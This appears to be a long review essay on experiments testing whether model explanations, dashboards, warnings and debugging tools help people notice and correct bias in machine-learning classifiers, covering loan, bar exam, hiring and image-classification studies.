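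Trust may also come first here, since someone who already trusts the model might assume that it would treat them well. An experiment in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) avoids this problem by assigning the outcome at random. Its 579 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, were told that an algorithm had judged whether they qualified for "Master" status, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Half also saw error rates that were much higher for some groups, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, while the others saw nearly equal rates. Everyone had to pass a quiz on this information before learning their own result.

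Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than workers who passed (about 0.7 standard deviations). Unequal error rates lowered the rating by 0.40 points (about 0.3 standard deviations). The effect of failing is smaller than 1.26, as one would expect when trust can no longer influence the answer, but it is still more than twice the effect of unequal error rates, a bias that every participant had read about.

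Some of the increase in trust with the fairer model may be relief at a better personal outcome. The original model approved so few women that a woman reading its explanations had good reason to expect a refusal. About half of the participants were women, and equal approval rates would have changed that expectation for many of them. Kaufman and colleagues recorded what outcomes participants expected for themselves but do not report whether these expectations differed between the two models.

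### Seeing the bias and choosing it anyway

An earlier study by an overlapping team shows more clearly how self-interest affects trust, because participants saw each model's returns directly and didn't have to infer anything from feature weights. Gaba and colleagues gave 1,326 participants 48 rounds of the same choice between a fair and a biased investment model, without the warning labels used later. In one round, the fair model returned 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women.

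When participants invested for themselves and the biased model favoured their own gender, only 17.3% of the men and 26.1% of the women picked the fair one. When the biased model favoured the other gender, those shares rose to 49.6% and 68.5%. Participants who invested for a client of unspecified gender were less affected by which gender the bias favoured. These choices are a doubtful measure of trust, because a woman who picks the model that pays women more may fully understand its bias, and her choice is little evidence of whether she would trust it to treat anyone else fairly. The participants also had no real money at stake.

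People also chose the fair model more often when the returns were in text (49.8% of rounds) than in bar charts (34.8%). Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to subtract one gender's return from the other's, while a tall bar draws attention to the largest profit.

That advantage did not reappear in their second experiment, in which 410 people saw either text, in eight wordings, or bar charts, in four styles. The fair model did slightly better with charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). The researchers argue that the two experiments aren't comparable, because the second used only two of the many sizes of bias in the first. They may be right, but then the benefit of text depends on the size of the bias, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance. The small reversal is also weak evidence. Its p-value is below 0.001, but the test used 9,600 percentages generated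 by repeatedly resampling the same 410 people, and resampling more often would make almost any difference look significant.

Both studies suggest that people respond more to a difference between groups when they don't have to work it out themselves, but neither shows that any one format is best for this. Explicit numbers helped in the first investment experiment and probably in the loan study, but the force plot aroused the most suspicion even though it had the same numbers as the waterfall plot.

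### What a well-calibrated fall in trust would look like

The students in the husky experiment were right to lose trust in their classifier, but explanations that lower trust in every model would have had the same effect. In *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021) propose a stricter standard, that an explanation should make people think a system is fairer if and only if it is fair. Their planned experiment would randomly assign people to a fair or an unfair loan system with one of four kinds of explanation, and include a group that sees no explanation. They would also check whether participants accept the study's definition of fairness.

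As with noticing, an explanation should widen the gap in trust between the sound model and the biased one. As an invented example, suppose people rate both models 4 out of 6 without an explanation. If they rate the sound model 4.2 and the biased one 2.5 with an explanation, their response is well calibrated. If the ratings are 2.7 and 2.5, the explanation has mostly lowered trust in both models.

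The loan study makes only part of this comparison. With the combined display, people trusted the fairer model more than the biased one by 0.44 standard deviations, which is the right direction and the study's most solid result on trust. But Kaufman and colleagues did not test the fairer model with a poor display or with none. People might have preferred it just as much from its recommendations alone, particularly if the pair who differed only in sex now received the same answer. The study also added explicit values only to displays of the biased model. The same values might have lowered trust in the fairer model, whose display also included the word "sex".

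The response was also modest, at 0.44 standard deviations, given that the biased model recommended loans to men about 17 times as often as to women. A reviewer who noticed such a bias should probably refuse to use the model, but the study did not ask participants whether they would. It did ask about trust after every case, so the researchers could have checked whether trust fell most where sex had the largest weight. That pattern would be much better evidence that people were responding to the bias itself, but the paper reports only totals over the seven cases for each display.

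## Accurate but irrelevant information that makes a biased model look fair

In the loan study, people who could open extra charts became slightly less suspicious of a biased model, even though the charts were accurate. Correll and colleagues tested a similar effect with their bar exam model, whose bias is much cruder. It fails every Black man and passes everyone else.

The model is bad even when judged on accuracy alone. It is right 93.7% of the time, but a rule that passes everybody would be right 94.8% of the time. The model differs from that rule only on Black men, so for every 1,000 people it wrongly fails 11 more Black men than it correctly fails, which means most of the Black men it fails would have passed. Still, 93.7% sounds impressive to anyone who doesn't know that nearly everybody passes.

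### Three dashboards for one model

Each participant saw one of three dashboards about this model. Twenty-eight people saw the one with the least information, 27 saw one with more, and 28 saw one with all of it. The added information was accurate but superfluous or irrelevant to how the model reached its predictions.

People who saw all the information agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% for other participants. They also followed its wrong predictions more often (89.3% vs. 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, about 50% higher than the 16.8 among people whose dashboard showed the least information.

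Both groups followed wrong predictions more often than predictions in general, which suggests that they couldn't tell which ones were wrong. The rate at which they followed wrong predictions also combines two kinds of mistakes. Someone who accepts a wrong prediction that a Black man will fail is acting on the model's bias, while accepting a wrong prediction that a white woman will pass is an ordinary error that a fair model could also have caused.

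The groups were small. For example, 12 of the 28 people who saw the barest dashboard mentioned a race or gender problem, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 61%. A bigger limitation for the question of feature explanations is that no dashboard showed feature importance, so participants had to work out from other information that race and sex determined every prediction. The study therefore tests the effect of giving people more material that resembles an explanation, but it can't show whether feature attributions would have reassured them too.

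### When more information raises trust

In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues coined the term *trust junk* for displays that raise trust without any meaningful connection to the model or data. Their examples include the logos of respected organisations and buttons that do nothing. Accurate technical information can also be trust junk. For example, a designer might cite papers on deep learning techniques similar to the model's, which could make people trust the model more without helping them understand it.

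The review by Wall and colleagues also shows that adding information doesn't always raise trust. In one study they cite, too much information eroded it. In another, on charts of COVID-19 deaths, people most trusted the simplest forecasts, but the charts showing them led to the worst predictions of the trend. One participant found a single line clearer and more confident, while another distrusted charts with few lines because the forecasters might not have investigated enough.

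Simple explanations can also make a biased system look fair. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research by Lünich and Keller in which students thought simplified decision trees were fairer than more complex explanations, although the underlying decisions were equally biased. The dashboard result is therefore weak support for a general rule that shorter explanations are safer, because the extra material was irrelevant to the bias and a short display can be just as irrelevant.

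Part of the effect may come from the mere presence of an explanation. In the main experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people in three equal groups practised choosing the best age to claim an American state pension. One group got no explanations, one got explanations that contained nothing new, and one got informative explanations. On ten further problems without help, the group that had seen informative explanations made smaller errors than the group whose explanations contained nothing new (p = 0.0025), but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations.

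Empty explanations don't always hide bias, though. *Beyond Satisfaction* also cites a content moderation study in which empty explanations made people perceive less bias in decisions by human moderators but not by AI moderators. Correll and colleagues did not include a dashboard with the same amount of empty material, so they can't separate the effect of the additional facts from that of having more material on the screen.

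### An explanation that leaves out race

The dashboards showed only true information, whereas the misleading explanations in *How do I fool you?* left out features that the model used. That model relied on race and gender to predict which defendants were too risky to release. The 41 experts in the study were law students familiar with bail decisions, and each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations.

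| What the student saw | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with relevant criminal history, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the difference between students whose explanation showed race and gender and those whose explanation didn't is too large to be chance. All three explanations matched the model's predictions in at least 97% of cases, so checking how often an explanation agreed with the model would have reassured a student whichever one they had seen.

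The second row is the most useful for judging the dashboards. Showing relevant criminal history beside race and gender did almost nothing to make the model acceptable. However, before the experiment, the researchers had asked every student which features a bail model should leave out, and race and gender topped the list. That question may have led the students to look for those features.

Six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, and only one of them trusted it. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that reviewers are harder to mislead when they can ask how a model treats different races.

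### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

An explanation can hide a bias even when nobody intends to mislead reviewers. The simple stand-in that LIME fits to a model may match the model less closely for some groups than for others. Its *fidelity* is the share of cases in which its prediction matches the model's. Suppose Black men were 3% of the people in the bar exam data, and the biased model predicted that all of them would fail and everyone else would pass. A stand-in that predicted a pass for everyone would have 97% fidelity but would mismatch the model for every Black man.

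Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured gaps in explanation fidelity between groups on four real datasets, including one on law students and the bar exam. They used race and sex only to compare groups, not as model inputs. For a neural network that predicted bar results, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For a logistic regression on the same data, the gap was 2 points, probably because LIME's linear formula suits a linear model better.

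SHAP showed no gap when it used all the features, because its scores then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when SHAP used fewer features, a limit designers often set to make explanations readable.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how these errors affect the apparent fairness of a model. Let $B(x)$ be the model's decision and $E(x)$ the stand-in's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If each gap is men's approval rate minus women's, then

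$$\text{gap}_E - \text{gap}_B = \text{mean}_{\text{men}}(E-B) - \text{mean}_{\text{women}}(E-B).$$

In an invented example, a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while its stand-in approves 60% of men and 55% of women. The stand-in overstates the approval rate for women by 15 percentage points, which shrinks the gap between men and women from 20 points to 5. A reviewer who studied the stand-in would think the model much fairer than it is. A stand-in's errors can also make a fair model look biased.

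Across the four datasets, the fidelity gaps were largest for the least fair models, where reviewers most need faithful explanations. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so developers can't check only minorities. In a simulation, an admissions officer's decisions became less accurate for one sex as the fidelity gap grew. But the officer's error rates came from user studies of a different task, so the simulation shows what would follow from those assumptions, not how real reviewers behave.

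Text classifiers have similar problems. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations of sentences about men and women, using six attribution methods and five language models. They measured the explanations' faithfulness, complexity, and stability under small changes to the input. Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a significant difference between the sexes, and 54.8% showed a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations. Differences remained common in models trained from scratch on sentence pairs identical except for gendered words. However, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, and the models trained on those pairs had to identify gender, which a loan or bar exam model doesn't do.

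For images, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that Grad-CAM heatmaps were more diffuse for men and matched the relevant features less well.

A newer risk comes from language models that turn SHAP values into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable predictions from four datasets, again including the bar exam data. Some of the texts contained plausible but false statements. Certain feature values triggered these statements, so groups in which those values were more common got less faithful explanations. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference.

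When the researchers gave the language models an applicant's protected attributes, the models also explained less to some historically disadvantaged groups or described them more negatively. Withholding the attributes mostly removed these differences but didn't correct the false statements. Van den Bulck and colleagues had no human reviewers, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice the differences or judge the underlying model differently because of them.

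### Explanations that look sensible

Reviewers usually can't check an explanation against the model, so they may judge it by whether it resembles their own reasoning. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir et al., 2019) tested this with 60 students and a simulated system that told cats from dogs. Each student reviewed 40 photographs and the system's answers, of which either 95% or 70% were correct. One group saw highlights on useful features such as eyes, ears and paws, a second saw them on the background or on nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw no highlights.

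The students then predicted whether the system would classify 50 new photographs correctly, and estimated its overall accuracy. Those who had seen odd highlights expected more mistakes than those who had seen sensible highlights (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001), although all three groups had seen the system make the same number of mistakes. They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy than students who had seen no highlights. Sensible highlights did not raise perceived accuracy compared with no highlights.

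The researchers drew all the highlights by hand, so none reflected what a model had used. The experiment shows that people react to whether an explanation makes sense to them, regardless of whether it is faithful to the model. Distrusting a model that appears to rely on the grass is reasonable if the explanation is right. But the same reaction would lead people to distrust a sound model with a poor explanation, and it would not help them detect a bias that looks sensible. Participants in this experiment would probably have found heatmaps that marked the faces of doctors and nurses sensible.

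### Would feature weights have exposed the model?

Feature explanations, which the dashboards left out, would arguably have exposed the bar exam model. Its rule uses only race and sex, so they would be the only features with any weight. The law students rejected the bail model when they saw those features, and explicit feature values increased perceived bias in the loan study.

Shapley values show how strong this reply is. Suppose that 6% of applicants are Black, half of each racial group are men, and the calculation treats the features as independent. The expected chance of a "pass" prediction is then 0.97 before any feature is known.

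| Applicant | Score for race | Score for sex | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | −0.705 | −0.265 | Fail |
| Black woman | −0.235 | +0.265 | Pass |
| Any other man | +0.045 | −0.015 | Pass |
| Any other woman | +0.015 | +0.015 | Pass |

The explanation for a Black man strongly suggests bias. But for 94% of applicants the bars would be very short, and ten applicants drawn at random would include no Black person about 54% of the time. Submodular pick wouldn't help, because race and sex have some weight in every case, so any single case would cover both. A reviewer might still be alarmed that no other feature had any weight. Even then, separate bars for race and sex don't make it obvious that the model fails only people who are both Black and male.

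The reply is therefore probably right about this model, as long as the display includes Black applicants. It is much less convincing for a model that uses a proxy, because showing a bar for college did almost nothing to help people detect the bias in the loan model that penalised women's colleges.

An experiment could test the reply by randomly giving people the barest or the fullest dashboard, with or without feature weights. Everyone would see the same applicants, including several Black men and women, and would answer an open question about the model's faults before any question about fairness. Half the participants would judge a model that doesn't use race or sex, to measure false alarms. Another group could see a chart of the same size with no information about the model, like the empty explanations in the pension study.

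Such an experiment would need many more people than the dashboard study had. Suppose that showing weights raises the share of people who notice the bias from 40% to 80% on the dashboard with the least information, but only from 20% to 40% on the one with the most. The researchers would need about 157 people in each of the four groups that judge the biased model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference between these gains. Groups of the same size for the sound model would bring the total to 1,256, not counting the group with the empty chart.

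Designers could add weights and keep all the additional material if weights helped equally on both dashboards. If weights helped less on the fuller dashboard, designers would also have to remove some of that material.

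## Warnings, lists of suspected biases, and reviewers who mark wrong features

Reviewers who see only feature weights have to work out what to suspect. Some interfaces give them a hint, such as a warning about a feature, a list of differences between groups, or an image region that may be spurious. Others let reviewers mark features that the model should stop using. A hint can make people object to sound models too, as the warning in the 200-person dog-breed study seems to have done. It can also draw attention away from faults it doesn't mention.

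### A warning when someone selects race

In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) gave people ten minutes to build the most accurate loan model they could from 10,000 American mortgage applications. Participants ticked the features they wanted, chose one of three algorithms, saw the model's accuracy and could then try again. Half of them saw a one-line warning if they ticked race, gender or ethnicity, saying that the selected fields could introduce bias, but they could ignore it. After training, this half also saw a chart of the model's true positive rate (the share of applicants approved in the original data whom the model also approves) for each demographic group.

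The researchers recruited 48 people and excluded 14 who failed attention checks or didn't follow the instructions, which left 17 in each group. Those who saw only accuracy used 2.35 of the three sensitive features in their final models, on average, and those who saw the warning and chart used 1.12 (p = 0.002). The fairness score for each model was its largest difference in true positive rate (TPR) between any two groups $g$ and $h$ on any of the three attributes $a$:

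$$\text{gap} = \max_{a}\,\max_{g,h \in a}\,\bigl|\text{TPR}_g - \text{TPR}_h\bigr|.$$

For example, a model whose rates differed by 6 percentage points between two racial groups and by 3 between men and women would have a gap of 0.06. The average gap was 0.142 without the warning and chart and 0.047 with them (p = 0.003). Participants were told to maximise accuracy, but Li and Toxtli-Hernández don't report the accuracy of the final models, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, was lost in reducing the gaps.

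These effects are large for such a small intervention, but they are weak evidence that participants noticed bias themselves. The warning depends only on a column's name and appears before there is a model to inspect. It would also appear for a lender whose model needs the applicant's sex to avoid overestimating women's risk, and it would not appear for possible proxies for sex, such as working hours or attendance at a women's college. The chart could reveal a proxy's effect but not which feature caused it. Everyone in the group got both the warning and the chart, so the study can't separate their effects.

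The chart also uses the lenders' past decisions as the correct answers. An applicant whom a lender wrongly refused doesn't count towards the true positive rate, so a model could have equal rates for all groups and still repeat the lenders' bias.

People who saw the warning and chart rated their own models slightly less acceptable for real loan decisions than other participants rated theirs (3.05 versus 3.60 out of 7), although their models were fairer. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Li and Toxtli-Hernández interpret it as healthy caution, which is plausible because the other participants had seen nothing to worry them.

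Professionals respond similarly. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024), 51 data scientists built loan models in a programming notebook. Some saw notifications about protected attributes, possible proxies, missing data and differences between groups throughout the work, some saw them only at the end, and some never saw them. Participants who saw them throughout were far less likely to use protected attributes as predictors than those who never saw them. They were also more sceptical of their models and less comfortable deploying them. Those without notifications did not calculate the same information themselves, so even data scientists may need a prompt to look for this kind of bias.

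In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two other prompts on 12 data scientists: a short story about unfair lending, and Aequitas, a toolkit that audits a model for differences between groups. Both led to fairer models than no prompt. Aequitas improved fairness more but required more mental effort. The researchers report that neither reduced accuracy, but 12 people are too few to rule out a modest loss. The story mentioned unfair offers to women, so anyone who then checked the model for sex bias had already been given a hint. Dong and colleagues cite interviews in which fairness toolkits made practitioners more aware of bias but risked encouraging a checkbox culture and drawing attention away from broader harms.

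### Twelve suspected biases, listed or highlighted

Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) measured this narrowing in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*. They asked 16 people who train models at a large technology company to audit two fictional models that rated employees as below, meeting or above requirements. For each combination of ethnicity and gender, a tool calculated ten performance measures, such as accuracy and the share of people rated "above". It flagged a measure if the group's result differed from everyone else's with p < 0.05.

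Each participant used two versions of the tool, in varying order and with different data. One version showed all the measures and highlighted the 12 flagged ones in yellow. The other listed only the 12, and participants could click on a group's name to see the rest. The researchers made sure everyone knew about this option. Participants had up to ten minutes per version to bookmark whatever deserved further investigation.

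| Average per participant | List | Highlighting | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged measures bookmarked | 8.19 | 7.31 | 0.195 |
| Other measures bookmarked | 0.56 | 2.25 | 0.014 |
| Share of bookmarks that the tool had flagged | 94.1% | 77.5% | 0.002 |
| Minutes spent | 6.58 | 7.73 | 0.152 |

People bookmarked only a quarter as many unflagged measures with the list as without it. Their reasons for choosing unflagged measures were sensible. Some picked extreme values, such as a group in which the model gave a "below" rating to everyone who should not have received one. One person thought wrongly low ratings did the most harm, and another worried about groups with few examples in the training data.

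A significance test can easily miss bias against small groups. In one of the tool's screens, the model recognised none of the Hispanic men who deserved an "above" rating, but 85% of everyone else who deserved one. Even this large difference had a p-value as high as 0.035, presumably because there were so few such men. With fewer still, the tool would have left the difference off its list.

The test also produces false alarms. If a company has eight combinations of ethnicity and gender, the tool tests 80 measures, and about four will have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if the model treats everyone alike. The study had no answer key for which differences mattered, so the list may have led participants to miss real biases, avoid false alarms, or both. It clearly narrowed what they considered, but they didn't seem to mind. Eight preferred the list, seven preferred the highlighting and one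 was neutral.

### Tracing a path from sex to income

D-BIAS (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) is a tool that shows the columns of a dataset as a network, with arrows from presumed causes to effects. It can list every path from gender to income. In census data, one path runs from gender to weekly hours to income, because women more often work part-time. A bar for "hours worked" in a feature explanation doesn't show that connection. The user decides which arrows are unfair and weakens or deletes them, and the tool generates new training data to match.

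Suppose that gender is the only cause of hours in the network, and that men work $\beta = 6$ hours more than women on average. With $s = 1$ for men and 0 for women, and $c$ for the remaining terms, the new hours are

$$\text{hours} = c + \alpha\beta s + (1-\alpha)\beta r.$$

The user sets $\alpha$, and $r$ is a random number that has roughly the same distribution as $s$ but is unrelated to the person's gender. Weakening the arrow by 75% makes $\alpha = 0.25$, so the average difference between men and women shrinks to 1.5 hours, and the random term restores some of the lost variation. The tool then rescales the column to its original average and spread.

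Ghai and Mueller kept the arrow from hours to income, which they considered fair, and deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and hours. The gap between the shares of men and women with high incomes fell from 19 percentage points to 6. A model trained on the new data was 75% accurate at predicting people's original incomes, compared with 82% for a model trained on the original data with gender removed.

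The network gives reviewers the same kind of information as Goyal and colleagues' chart of colleges and gender, but an algorithm has to infer it and makes mistakes. Its first network for the census data had marital status causing gender. On the criminal justice data, it drew an arrow between age and race because the white defendants in the sample were older. A user who trusts the network may remove harmless connections or overlook a proxy that has no arrow. A user can also add bias, as Ghai and Mueller showed when they widened the income gap to 37 points by strengthening two arrows.

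In a user study of D-BIAS, ten people, mostly graduate students, used both D-BIAS and a simpler tool that removed bias automatically at the press of a button. The researchers set the simpler tool's final fairness and accuracy figures to match those D-BIAS reaches when someone deletes every unfair arrow. Participants rated each tool on three five-point trust questions, including whether they could rely on it to identify and remove bias. They trusted D-BIAS more and found it easier to interpret, but also harder to use and more mentally demanding (p < 0.05 for each).

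Participants' trust in D-BIAS was trust in a tool for repairing data, so it can't be compared with the trust in classifiers that other studies measured. It may come from having control, as one participant suggested: "It feels like I have a say". The study didn't include a failed repair, so we can't tell whether people would have trusted D-BIAS just as much after deleting the wrong arrows. All ten participants completed the set tasks, which included identifying proxies, but they had a tutorial, could ask a moderator for help, and knew from the task that there were proxies to find.

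### Spurious image features proposed by a machine

For images, the equivalent of a list of suspected biases is a set of pictures in which the classifier may have used the wrong region. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, produce such a set by comparing two heatmaps. The first is a Grad-CAM heatmap of what the classifier used. The second comes from a separate model for each class, which learns to predict from the classifier's internal activity whether it will misclassify an image. SHAP values for that model indicate which visual patterns belong to the class more reliably. If the two heatmaps differ enough on a correctly classified image, the tool flags the image and a developer decides whether the feature the classifier used is spurious. The tool can then find other images with the same feature.

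The examples are convincing. The classifier had relied on the court for one picture of a tennis racquet, and on the tracks for a train. But the tool flagged 35% to 40% of the images in each test set, or about 800 to 900 of the 2,250 images in the smallest. Many flags repeat a few associations, so a developer wouldn't have to judge each one separately. Dammu and Shah did not test the tool with reviewers, so their results don't show what share of the flags people would confirm. The second models predicted the classifier's mistakes with at least 95% accuracy on average, but that doesn't establish that the patterns they rely on are part of the object.

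The tool also depends on the classifier making mistakes. Dammu and Shah acknowledge that if a spurious feature always appears with a class, the second model may treat it as reliable. If every wolf in a dataset stands in snow, the tool might not flag the snow, and a developer who relied on the flags would have less reason to question it than someone looking at the photographs without the tool.

Newer tools describe suspected biases in words. *SPELUNKA* (2026) combines automatic image captions with a language model to propose associations that a vision-language model has learned, without anyone labelling groups or inspecting images. It often outperformed other automatic methods at finding features that predict which images the model retrieves. Associations that predict retrieval are real, but someone still has to judge whether they are faults, and a comparison between algorithms doesn't measure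 how well people do that.

In *Clarify* (2024), non-experts describe in a sentence what a classifier has misunderstood, and the system uses the description to retrain it. In user studies, these descriptions improved the classifier's performance on its worst-performing groups in two datasets. So non-experts can describe a fault without a list to choose from, at least when that is their task.

### When the errors come early or late

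Reviewers can also correct an explanation directly, for instance by moving a highlighted region to where it should be. The system then trains the model on the corrections. This works only if the corrections are good, and the order in which reviewers see cases might affect their quality. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and others, people who saw a system succeed early came to rely on it too much, while people who saw early errors underestimated it. However, the participants could not correct the system.

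In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (December 2025), Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested order effects on corrections. Their 713 participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier was fictional, and the researchers placed the boxes.

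In the first experiment, 359 people each checked the same 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were right. For one group, 40% were right in the first half and 80% in the second. Another group saw the reverse, and a third saw 60% throughout.

| | Errors mostly early | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of corrections (overlap with the true position) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
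| Agreement with wrong boxes, easy photographs | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, hard photographs | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Perceived accuracy and trust (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

The agreement rows give the average overlap between a participant's final box and the model's wrong one. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face and the others missed it, so even perfect corrections would score 0.125. On easy photographs, participants scored close to that. On hard ones, the final boxes of participants who had seen most of the errors early had less overlap with the wrong boxes, but this didn't raise their overall accuracy. They may have known that a box was wrong without being able to find the face. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.91).

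In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone they were updating the model. In the second session, all groups saw the same boxes. Accuracy averaged 0.78 in every group, agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.63, and trust ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.82). Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update.

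False alarms were a bigger problem than order. In the first experiment, when the model's box was exactly right on a hard photograph, its overlap with the participant's final box averaged only 0.67, so people were moving correct boxes. A model trained on those corrections would learn to use the wrong parts of the image.

Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects do not seriously hinder this kind of correction, and their evidence is good for misplaced boxes. But finding a spurious feature is a different task from theirs, in which participants knew that every box should surround a face and the errors had no pattern to discover. A reviewer who must infer from several X-rays that a model relies on a hospital tag might be more affected by which X-rays come first.

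### Removing concepts and retraining

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra had people judge what a model relied on overall rather than in individual cases. A *concept bottleneck model* scores an image on a set of concepts, then combines the scores into an answer. Six computer science graduate students reviewed the concepts used by models that distinguished waterbirds from land birds, or cats from dogs, and marked the concepts they considered spurious. Some models represented concepts as image patches, and others as words such as "beach" or "hooked beak".

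Deleting the marked concepts is often not enough. A model that learned to rely on backgrounds may have little else to go on, and if it trains again on the same photographs, it can find a substitute. One model that had lost "forest" and "tree" turned to "bamboo". The researchers' method, CBDebug, therefore uses the marked concepts to change how much each training photograph counts. It trains a helper to distinguish the real pairings of concept scores and labels from pairings with the labels shuffled. If $\eta$ is the helper's estimated probability that a pairing is shuffled, the photograph's weight is

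$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

For example, a dataset might have 50 photographs of waterbirds and 50 of land birds, with 45 of each showing the bird's usual background. Shuffling the labels would give about 25 photographs of each combination of bird and background. Only 5 waterbirds are on land, so each gets $\eta = 25/30$ and a weight of 5, while each waterbird on water gets a weight of $25/45$, or about 0.56. Each combination then counts as 25 photographs, and the background no longer predicts the bird. CBDebug also mixes images of the unwanted concepts into photographs with low weights.

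The table gives the percentage accuracy on whichever group each model handled worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Model and task | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| Patches, cats and dogs | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Words, birds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

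Deletion alone made the models with word concepts worse. They used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 patches in the other models, so each deletion did more damage. CBDebug improved all four models, although its result for the bird model with word concepts varied widely between sessions (a standard deviation of 16 points).

The instructions helped the students notice spurious concepts by explaining spurious features with the example of wolves and snow, and by telling them that the researchers had added potentially spurious words to the list. The study had no sound model for comparison, so it can't show how many harmless concepts such instructions lead people to remove, though disagreement between reviewers gives some idea. The two students who judged each model agreed on average 97.9% of the time for bird patches and 82.4% for cat and dog patches, but only 51.4% and 44.8% for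 words, so one must often have removed a word that the other kept. The retraining helped anyway, probably because backgrounds overlap, and someone who marks "lake" but misses "harbor" has still identified many of the photographs with water.

The researchers also used a language model, GPT-3.5, instead of the students for the word concepts. It removed more concepts on average than the students, and CBDebug's worst-group accuracy was similar, at 58.3% for birds and 87.5% for cats and dogs. On another task, telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

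The instructions given to GPT-3.5 defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and is linked to the label only through bias in the data. This definition can identify the beach as spurious in a photo of a bird, but it doesn't work for a proxy such as an applicant's working hours. Asking crowd workers what belongs to the object has the same limitation.

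## Whether explanations change reviewers' decisions

Most reviewers can't retrain a model and only decide whether to follow its recommendation in each case. They can be swayed by a bias they never notice, or they can notice a bias and follow the model anyway. People did the latter in the loan study by Goyal and colleagues, where the bar chart exposed the gender bias but led people to accept fewer women.

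### A hiring assistant that always prefers one sex

In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people recruited online to act as hiring managers. In each of 60 trials, participants chose between two candidates after seeing each candidate's headshot and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with recommendations from an "AI assistant", and the last 20 alone. Each set of 20 included 14 choices between a man and a woman.

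The assistant was a simple rule that recommended the man in every mixed-gender pair to about half of the participants and the woman to the rest. Some participants in each group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the assistant would have chosen the other candidate if that candidate's education score had been higher.

In mixed pairs these explanations were false and never mentioned sex. The rule used only sex, so no education score would have changed the recommendation. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to plausible explanations that hide the bias. Many more people might have objected to a true counterfactual explanation, such as "The assistant would have chosen the woman if she had been a man."

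The 294 participants who passed quality checks followed the assistant's recommendation 70% of the time when the candidates' qualifications were comparable. By chance, they would have agreed with it about half the time, because it favoured men for some participants and women for others. The 70% rate is what would result if participants let the assistant decide 40% of the time and chose at random otherwise. Explanations did not significantly change this rate (p = 0.12) or participants' stated trust (p = 0.38).

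An optional final question let participants report anything they had noticed about the tool. Only eight mentioned a systematic bias, though others may have noticed it and not written it down. Fifty-one people paid enough attention to guess at the tool's rule but still missed the bias. They suggested, for example, that it gave extra weight to education or preferred the candidate on the left.

### How choices can shift without noticing

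Kuhl and Bush also compared people's unaided choices before and after the recommendations. People who had seen no explanations shifted towards the sex the assistant favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted away from it. The difference between these shifts was significant (p = 0.003).

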